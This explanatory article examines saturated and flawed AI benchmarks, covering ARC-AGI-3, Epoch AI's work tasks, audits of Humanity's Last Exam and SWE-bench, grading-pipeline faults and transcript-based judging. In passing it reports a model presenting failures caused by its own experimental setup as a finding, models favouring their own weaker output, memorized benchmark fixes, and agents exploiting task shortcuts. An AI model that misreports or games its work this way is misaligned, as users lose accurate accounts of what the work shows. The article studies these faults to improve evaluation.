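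Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Excluding people who failed a level made the baseline harder to beat, but the human players had no scratchpad, which made it easier.

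ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A perfect score is no evidence about work where people disagree about the goal or nobody can be sure the job is finished.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has begun to test models on that kind of work, using its own staff's jobs. The idea began with one researcher, Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how he picked tasks he did regularly and tried to get AI agents to do them, but the agents failed every one.

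In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the share of them that its work meets. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 65%.

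Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and again none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. They were also only three points apart on Artificial Analysis's index, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195*.

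The November report found four general faults in the models' research work:

- They reused existing ideas when they should have come up with new ones.
- They relied on their first attempts.
- They struggled to pick out the key findings.
- They preferred their own output to better work by people.

Hong and colleagues give two examples from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them. Claude Fable 5.1, asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, put in so much information that the chart was hard to read, even though it had plenty of examples to follow. An Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same task.

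An ordinary benchmark would probably miss these faults. A typical data-analysis question supplies sound data and specifies the number to calculate, so it doesn't test whether a model would detect data from a broken experiment or question whether the number was worth calculating.

Models did meet the standard on some narrower work. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In October, Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping a task that models usually do well lowers the average, so the October average slightly understates how much of the work models can do.

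The 17-point gap is uncertain because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by about 25 points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The October results are another reason for caution, since GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI but the two tied on Epoch AI's work. The index and the work test clearly don't measure the same thing, but a few more rounds would show more reliably which models do better on each.

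A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. An employer would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time.

Scores on other tests of professional work also depend heavily on the standard for success. AA-Briefcase gives models projects based on thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge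 whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate has risen from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8%, achieved by Fable 5.

### Fourteen retired tests

Artificial Analysis compares models using an index that combines several tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in version 5.0 of the index and 14 legacy tests.

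| Area | Legacy tests | Tests in the current index |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | LiveCodeBench, SciCode, Terminal-Bench Hard, Terminal-Bench 2.1, FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 2.0 |
| Mathematics and science | MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, CritPt | CritPt v2 (hard subset), Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Knowledge and general reasoning | MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR | HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience |
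| Office work and customer service | τ²-Bench Telecom, τ³-Banking | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf |

GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice tests on the legacy list, have no multiple-choice successor in the index. Models can use tools in six of the nine current tests, and those six make up 70% of the total score. Much of the change is therefore a shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

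Some current tests also have stricter marking. On AutomationBench-AA, where models automate office software, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safeguard. On FrontierCode 2.0, a model scores zero on a task if it fails any essential check. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, scores separately how often a model invents an answer and how often it is right. These rules can reveal a fault in a model that otherwise completes the task.

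Several of the 14 tests on the legacy list are there because a newer version or a harder selection of items replaced them, so a test's place on the list doesn't prove that models mastered it. For example, the index uses the 40 hardest of CritPt v2's 70 problems. A model that fails more of these isn't necessarily making a new kind of mistake.

Models still have room to improve on the harder follow-up tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models complete long tasks by typing commands, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to MindStudio.

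### New errors or only lower scores?

The size of a drop doesn't show whether a test has found anything new. HumanEval+ lowered GPT-4's score by only 12 points but revealed programs that were plainly wrong. ARC-AGI-3 lowered scores almost to zero, but the software connecting the models to the games may have been part of the cause.

| Change | Scores | What the change exposed | Position in late 2026 |
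|---|---|---|---|
| More tests for the same programs (HumanEval+) | GPT-4: 88.4%, then 76.2% | Mistakes on inputs that the old tests didn't include | Still in use in research on pretraining |
| More options and harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU | Mainly the limits of knowledge and reasoning already tested | Best models above 89% |
| A different kind of task (ARC-AGI-3) | Near saturation on ARC-AGI-2, then below 1% | Trouble with exploring, finding the goal and keeping track of progress | GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
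| A professional standard (Epoch AI's own work) | Near tie on the ECI, then a 17-point gap | Poor judgment about ideas, evidence and the quality of the model's own work | No model meets the standard |

Adding answer options and asking harder questions are the changes most likely to lower scores without testing a different ability. If a harder test measures the same ability as the old one, stronger models should still score higher, and models that tied on a good range of easier tests should usually still have similar scores. A large gap between such models, like the one on Epoch AI's tasks, is a sign that the new test measures something else, but it isn't proof, because models of very different ability can tie on a saturated test.

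Reading failed work is more informative than comparing total scores. For example, Epoch AI learned more from one misread experiment than from the 65% average, because the experiment showed what a user would need to check.

Of the four changes, stricter marking most clearly explains a drop in scores. Liu and colleagues marked the same programs twice, so only the tests could account for the difference. Epoch AI's tasks differ from ordinary benchmarks in length, openness and marking. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers could give models open-ended work that includes a few questions with definite answers, then mark it once with an answer key and once as an employer would.

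## When does a low score show a fault in the harder test instead?

Scores on a harder test can also drop because some of its items are faulty. The risk is greatest when designers keep only the items that current models fail, because a wrong answer key makes a correct answer look like a failure. Kelly and colleagues used a related filter for Humanity's First Exam, looking for simple prompts where a leading model's failure would be surprising.

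Suppose designers collect 1,000 candidate questions. The answer key is wrong on 30 of them (3%), and today's models solve 90% of the other 970. The designers discard every question that the models get right, which leaves 97 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. This filtering alone raises the share of faulty questions from 3% to 24% (30 of 127).

The better the models, the stronger the effect:

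| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

If a fraction f of the questions are faulty at the start and models solve a fraction s of the sound ones, the faulty fraction after filtering is f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

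This assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the key. If they did so on a fifth of the faulty questions, the filter would keep 24 of the 30, and the faulty share would be 20%. Reviewing the questions after the filter helps more, since catching half of the 30 would lower the share to 13%.

Faults also account for a growing share of the failures on a finished test as it ages, because models solve more of the sound items while the faulty ones stay in the test.

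### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI used a filter of this kind to build Humanity's Last Exam, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes. Contributors had to try each question on leading models before submitting it. If the question had an exact answer, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all had to get it wrong, as did two more models if it had no image. If it was multiple-choice, all but one of the models had to get it wrong. The best questions won prizes of $500 or $5,000, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

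Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If 3% of those attempts had wrong answers and all of these got through, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. The 3% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the faulty share could be large even if contributors weren't careless.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then helped cut the 13,000 to a public set of 2,500. The organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. After the release, the organizers offered rewards for reporting errors.

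In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organizers acknowledge that these scores are low partly by design, since they used the same four models to filter the questions. DeepSeek R1 was not used for filtering and still scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, which is better evidence that the questions were hard for models in general.

Scores then rose quickly. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at 30 percentage points in one year. By August, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, with 55.5% from one attempt at each of 2,158 text-only questions.

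### The audits and the organizers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using a literature-searching agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

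One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the correct answer was listed as oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that gave a more conventional answer would have been marked wrong, and its failure would have helped the question pass the filter.

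The organizers had run two audits of their own before the exam's release. Students from leading US universities solved a sample of 200 questions, and the organizers removed or revised questions with similar faults to those found, then repeated the process with 200 more. They estimated the final expert disagreement rate at 15.4% for the whole public set. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 points.

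In response to FutureHouse, the organizers also had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, so the counting rule may explain much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's figure. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The organizers also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

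The point about single reviewers is good, since one expert can easily be wrong about such specialized questions. The point about unpublished experience is a weaker defense, because if only the contributor can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model's different answer is wrong. A disagreement rate of 15 to 18% is also high for a test whose questions are supposed to have unambiguous, easily verifiable answers.

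A later audit found a similar rate in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only, multi-step reasoning questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 10% to 25%.

### What happened when researchers repaired the questions

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The organizers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the highest score that errors in the original exam allow.

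*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest repair so far. Experts, with help from models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question and answer were valid. Some revisions changed only the notation or the accompanying explanation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

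When comparing scores, the researchers therefore counted a question as revised only if it was text-only and its wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on these questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set. For most of the models, the gain on the full set was about 26% of the gain on the revised questions, which suggests that the researchers changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions.

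GPT-5.2 missed about 67% of the original questions, and repairing the faulty ones raised its score by 10 percentage points, so faults accounted for about 15% of its misses. The model still failed nearly half of the repaired questions, so a fault in a question doesn't prove that the model could have answered a sound version.

The faults hardly affected the ranking. Seven models gained between 8 and 12 points each, and none overtook another, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had been tied at 30.0%, ended up 0.6 points apart. Someone could still have used the faulty exam to compare models, but would have underestimated how much expert-level work they could do.

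Some repairs are debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a slower model accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often a model doing both jobs would accept its own draft. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips compute the two steps slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right for the algorithm in theory. But the original answer describes something that can happen on real hardware, so changing it also meant choosing one interpretation of the question.

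Models also helped check answers and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but some of the gain could come from reviewers leaning toward the models' answers.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem reported on the code-sharing site GitHub that a programmer later fixed. The model is given the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. To pass, that fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the new behavior and one to check that nothing else has broken.

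Programmers wrote those tests to check one fix, so the tests sometimes reject other fixes that work equally well. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which developers adopted widely. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 23, 2026) reports that the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

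That percentage applies to tasks selected because a model had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this way, and tasks with overly lenient tests would probably be among those o3 solved.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task, from a tool called Pylint, is to produce diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail.

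In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't ask for. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes a missing solution to an equation. The original programmer had fixed two other problems at the same time, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had various other faults.

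If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%. But OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly mentioned in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

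OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix from a short piece of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix, including exact line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. A model could partly guess a two-line fix from its description, so the quoted comment and the line numbers are stronger evidence of memorization. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how much contamination raised the scores.

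Faulty tests lowered the score of a capable model that had never seen the fixes, while a model that had memorized the fixes could score higher by supplying the names and settings the tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro

The day after the recommendation, a critic who had audited 100 random tasks warned that Pro was much worse than Verified, mainly because its tests often barely checked the required work. In one task, the original programmer had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests were based on that mistake, so a correct program fails them.

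Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. For these tasks, AI agents examined the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

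Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed the model toward the wrong behavior. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

A model that failed all of the broken 30% could score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done so by submitting incomplete work that passed lenient tests, guessing unstated requirements, or reproducing a memorized fix. Memorization probably matters less here than on Verified, because OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

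These faults did not cause most of the failures behind the first low scores on Pro. A model that scored 23.3% failed about 77% of the tasks. Even if it failed every broken task, at least 60% of its failures were on tasks that the audit did not find broken. By the time the best model scored 80.3%, it failed only about 20% of the tasks, and broken tasks could in principle account for all of those failures.

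### Faults in the marking program

A test can have sound questions and a correct key and still give a capable model a low score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They found 15 recurring kinds of fault, many of them in the software that sends questions to the model, picks out its answer and calculates the score. Four of the largest errors were:

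| Benchmark and model | Fault | Original score | Score after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | The program asked for at most 5 tokens, but the online service accepted no limit below 16, so every request failed | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | The program stopped the model at its first new line, before it had finished reasoning | 0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | One marking rule required the whole output to match the key, and another only the beginning | 0.3% | 80.0% |
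| CTI-Bench, one task, Gemma-4 | The program left unreadable answers out of the total | 100% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4's 0.3% score came from error messages that happened to contain the right letter. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were right, which gave it a perfect score. Counting the other 998 as wrong would give 0.2%, which is just as misleading. The 70.9% comes from a run in which the researchers used the same prompts and marking rules for every model wherever they could.

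The fault can also be in the prompt. CyberMetric's instructions contained a placeholder to show where the answer should go. One model copied the placeholder, two mostly returned nothing, and another continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

Unlike the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, these faults greatly changed the ranking. Under the common rules, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU's computer security test, all four models specialized for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their rules are the only correct ones, and some choices, such as whether to give partial credit, depend on what the designers wanted to measure.

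They also looked for errors in the answer keys by collecting 1,140 questions on which most of the models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker searched for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed an error in the key for 238, or 23.8%, and rejected the suspected error for 653, or 65.4%. Like OpenAI's 59.4%, the 23.8% is the error rate for a selected group of questions, not for the benchmarks as a whole. In this group, the key was right far more often than the models, so disagreement from most models isn't enough to show that the key is wrong.

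### How to tell a model's failure from a test's

The first step is to read the model's answers. An empty answer, an error message or a correct answer in an unexpected format suggests a fault in the marking program, and a tester can often find these in minutes.

Experts can then review the items that the best models fail, because faults are concentrated there. They should work out their own answers before they see the model's. More than one expert should review each item, because a single reviewer may miss the fact that justifies the answer key. They should also review a sample of the items that models pass, because lenient grading may have accepted bad work.

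For tasks with many possible solutions, testers can have several engineers solve the same task without seeing the tests. If the tests reject a program that the engineers agree is correct, the tests are too strict. On the Pylint task, this would probably have exposed that the tests required a function name the task didn't mention. Testers can also write deliberately incomplete programs, and if one passes, the tests are too lenient.

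A human baseline shows whether people with the right expertise, given the same information as the model, can do the items as written. A baseline for Humanity's Last Exam needs many specialists, because someone who can translate an inscription in Palmyrene script is unlikely to know about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. If a specialist independently reaches the official answer, the item is solvable, and a model that gets it wrong has probably made a real mistake.

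A specialist's failure is harder to interpret, because experts make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond, but that doesn't mean the other 35% of the questions are faulty. The case against the answer key is much stronger if several specialists work separately and all give the same answer, and it differs from the key. If they disagree with each other, testers should leave the question out of the score until someone can settle it.

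## What can a saturated benchmark still tell us?

Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro show that harder tests take a lot of work to build and are easy to get wrong. Testers can also keep an old test and study how models reach their correct answers. This requires transcripts, which are full records of how a model worked on an item, including its reasoning and tool use. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute increasingly analyzes transcripts as well as scores, partly to catch problems that would undermine its claims about what models can do.

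### Predicting ability from correct answers

If two models solve the same easy problem, the stronger one may solve it in a better way. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs and several other groups tested whether such differences predict how well models do on harder problems. They used existing tests of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and simulated saturation in five steps:

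1. **Group the models by date.** Eight models from one six-month period were the targets. Seven or eight from the previous period were the references.
2. **Split the items.** If the three strongest reference models all solved an item, it counted as saturated. All other items counted as unsaturated.
3. **Measure ability on the hard items.** Using item response theory, the researchers calculated each model's ability from the unsaturated items alone. This was the number to predict.
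4. **Compare correct transcripts.** A judge model read a saturated item and two correct transcripts, and had to say which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favor an answer for its position.
5. **Turn the verdicts into an ability.** The researchers already knew the reference models' abilities, so they could work out how the judge's preferences depended on the gap between two models. They then used this relationship to place each target.

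Suppose that when two reference models are one unit of ability apart, the judge picks the stronger one 73% of the time. If the judge picks a new model over a reference model 88% of the time, the new model is about two units more able than that reference model.

One physics question asked for the possible energies of a simple quantum system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recalled the key fact, called it "classic" and gave the right answer. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, derived the fact first. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer because of the derivation, whichever answer came first. But GLM-5.2 had also written that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1, when they add up to 2, and the judge missed the error.

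The main test had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. With scores alone, the researchers could do no better than assign every target the average ability of the reference models. That baseline had a mean squared error of 1.37, and the judge reduced it to 0.26, 5.3 times lower. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5.

| Subject | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, judge | Judge's error relative to the baseline | The same, using only items that every model solved |
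|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |

Simpler methods did much worse. Counting features such as length and expressions of doubt gave an error of 0.86, and having the judge rate one transcript at a time gave 1.01. In the physics example, the judge rated both transcripts 6 out of 10.

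The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the previous generation. Anyone following the trend would have predicted higher scores. Some of the judge's advantage therefore comes from detecting that the whole generation had improved, which is less useful than telling the models within it apart.

### Where the judge failed

The researchers also tested the method on earlier periods in mathematics and science. In four of the ten periods, including mathematics in early 2026, the judge did no better than the baseline, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

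The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models that showed their reasoning were added to the comparison. In mathematics, a judge from late 2024 underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the Rasch model, that is like predicting a 50% chance of solving a problem when the actual chance is 89 to 95%. The squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for the other three. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, but it was still large.

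The judge's standard for good work came from models that worked differently. This weakness matters because people most need a warning when a new kind of model is much more capable than the last. More transcripts don't necessarily help. In mathematics in early 2026, the predictions got worse as the judge was given more items, which suggests a consistent bias and not just noise.

### Two models that both score 100%

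When two models both have perfect scores, their transcripts may show which is stronger. The last column of the table is the closest match, because the judge saw only items that every model solved. The judge was still useful in coding and cybersecurity, but in science it did slightly worse than the baseline, with a wide margin of error. Science transcripts are often short, while coding agents can write the same working program in very different ways.

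Even in coding, the method can only detect fairly large differences. The early 2026 models had estimated coding abilities from 0.86 to 1.91, and the judge's typical error in that period was about 0.33. In science, their abilities ranged only from 1.22 to 1.76, and the typical error was 0.5, nearly as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest models. The judge could still have ranked them correctly if it overestimated them all by the same amount, but the typical error doesn't show whether the overestimates were equal.

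If the judge clearly prefers one of two coding agents with perfect scores, there is good reason to expect that agent to do better on harder work. If the judge's preferences are split, the agents may be equally able, or the items may be too easy to show a difference.

### What stronger agents exposed in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce results from a published scientific paper. The agent gets the paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 26.7% for GPT-5. But on December 3, 2025, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton declared the benchmark solved, according to the leaderboard's *Insights* page. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. After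 manual corrections to the grading, Opus 4.5 scored near the maximum.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) continued to study the test instead of retiring it. They used language models to search the agents' transcripts for suspicious behavior, then checked the flagged tasks and all failures by hand. Fifteen tasks had errors, such as an answer key that gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest. Twenty tasks, including four of those fifteen, allowed a shortcut. In one, the agent was supposed to run the code and report the label of the blue line on a graph, but it could guess the label from the plotting program's usual order of colors.

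High scores made the test easier to repair, because weaker agents hadn't revealed most of these faults. Those agents often got stuck installing software before they could take a shortcut or have a correct answer marked wrong.

The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. On the resulting 39-task benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, and several other agents scored 97.4%. So the shortcuts don't explain the high scores, although a perfect score on 39 tasks is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 7.4%.

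The researchers also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), with 19 tasks mostly from engineering and physics, which the original test didn't cover. Two of the 12 agents tested scored 100%, and the top five were statistically tied. This is evidence that the skill carries over to other fields, but with only 19 tasks, a perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of up to 15%. The last round of repairs may also have raised the scores. The researchers looked for faults in tasks that agents had failed and dropped five, but a similar search of the passed tasks might have found answers that should have been marked wrong.

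### Differences between agents with similar scores

Nadgir and colleagues then compared the agents on measures other than accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4% on v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. For someone with thousands of papers to check, that saving matters more than a difference of one task.

Five agents were also run five more times each to test their consistency. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. They lost confidence when commands failed along the way, although failed commands were unrelated to the final result. A user couldn't have used an agent's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

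The choice of scaffold made a very large difference:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 92.3 to 97.4% |

These runs used different reasoning settings, so the comparison isn't exact. But at the medium setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. The best scaffold for Opus 4.6 was the worst for GPT-5.4, so neither the model nor the scaffold alone explains the scores.

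Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in CORE-Agent and seven in OpenCode, but only one task failed in both. Some of that difference could be luck, since each combination ran once. Across all models, CORE-Agent's failures were mostly wrong calculations, while OpenCode's were mostly timeouts and software that wouldn't install. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the paper's code from scratch.

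### Does the agent help a person?

A high score on reproducing papers doesn't show how much time the agent saves a researcher. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized trial to find out, using 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Five people with master's degrees in data science each worked on ten papers, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI for five and no AI for the other five. In the sessions without AI, they could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. Sessions lasted at most three hours.

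Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Five of the 25 without the agent reached the time limit, and none of the 25 with it did, so the true difference is probably larger. The agent helped most with setting up software and running code.

In 19 of the 25 sessions that used the agent, it did everything except two setup steps. The trial therefore mostly compares a person with a lightly supervised agent, and provides less evidence about how well the two work together.

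The five participants also co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent, which could have affected how they worked. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been better than usual. The researchers had no independently verified results to compare with, so the trial measured speed but not correctness. It also couldn't measure what people learn about a paper by reproducing it themselves.

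### Can a judge revive an old ranking?

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to rank systems whose ordinary scores were nearly tied. They compared eight models on each of four benchmarks: HumanEval, GSM8K, MMLU and BFCL-v2, which tests the use of software tools. For each item, the judge, GPT-5.5, sorted the eight answers into rough tiers, and the answers then went into a knockout tournament.

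In each match, the judge compared two answers on fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and on a checklist. After close matches, GPT-5.5 added more specific questions to the checklist. One HumanEval exercise requires a function that returns true only if three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two. The first checklist covered only whether a program handled details missing from the tests. Later questions were about whether it rejected 3.0, which Python stores as a different type from 3.

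The tournament took about 12 calls to the model per item, compared with 28 for judging every pair. On HumanEval it cost about $59 instead of $174. Its rankings correlated with the all-pairs rankings at 0.83 to 1.00, and it produced the same winner on all four benchmarks.

These results show that the tournament gives nearly the same ranking as judging every pair, with fewer comparisons. They don't show that either ranking is right, because the same judge produced both. If GPT-5.5 favored a certain style of answer, both rankings would reflect that bias and still agree closely. Chen and colleagues also found that repeated tournaments gave nearly the same ranking, but a judge with a consistent bias would also produce similar rankings each time.

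The GSM8K results give reason to doubt the judge's ranking. GPT-5 answered 97.3% of the problems correctly, the second-highest score, but the judge ranked it seventh of eight, which is odd for a model that scored 95% on AIME 2025. The judge also considered completeness and clarity, so its ranking may partly reflect how fully a model explains school arithmetic.

The transcript study had a better check, because its researchers compared the judge's predictions with results on harder items. An even simpler check is possible on HumanEval, where Liu and colleagues found wrong programs by running more tests instead of asking a judge which program looked better.

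### Retire the test or keep using it?

Building a harder test takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says developers spent more than 40 hours on each task in a new coding benchmark. At that rate, 100 tasks would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The new test may not last long. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says models were saturating tests such as GPQA barely a year after their release.

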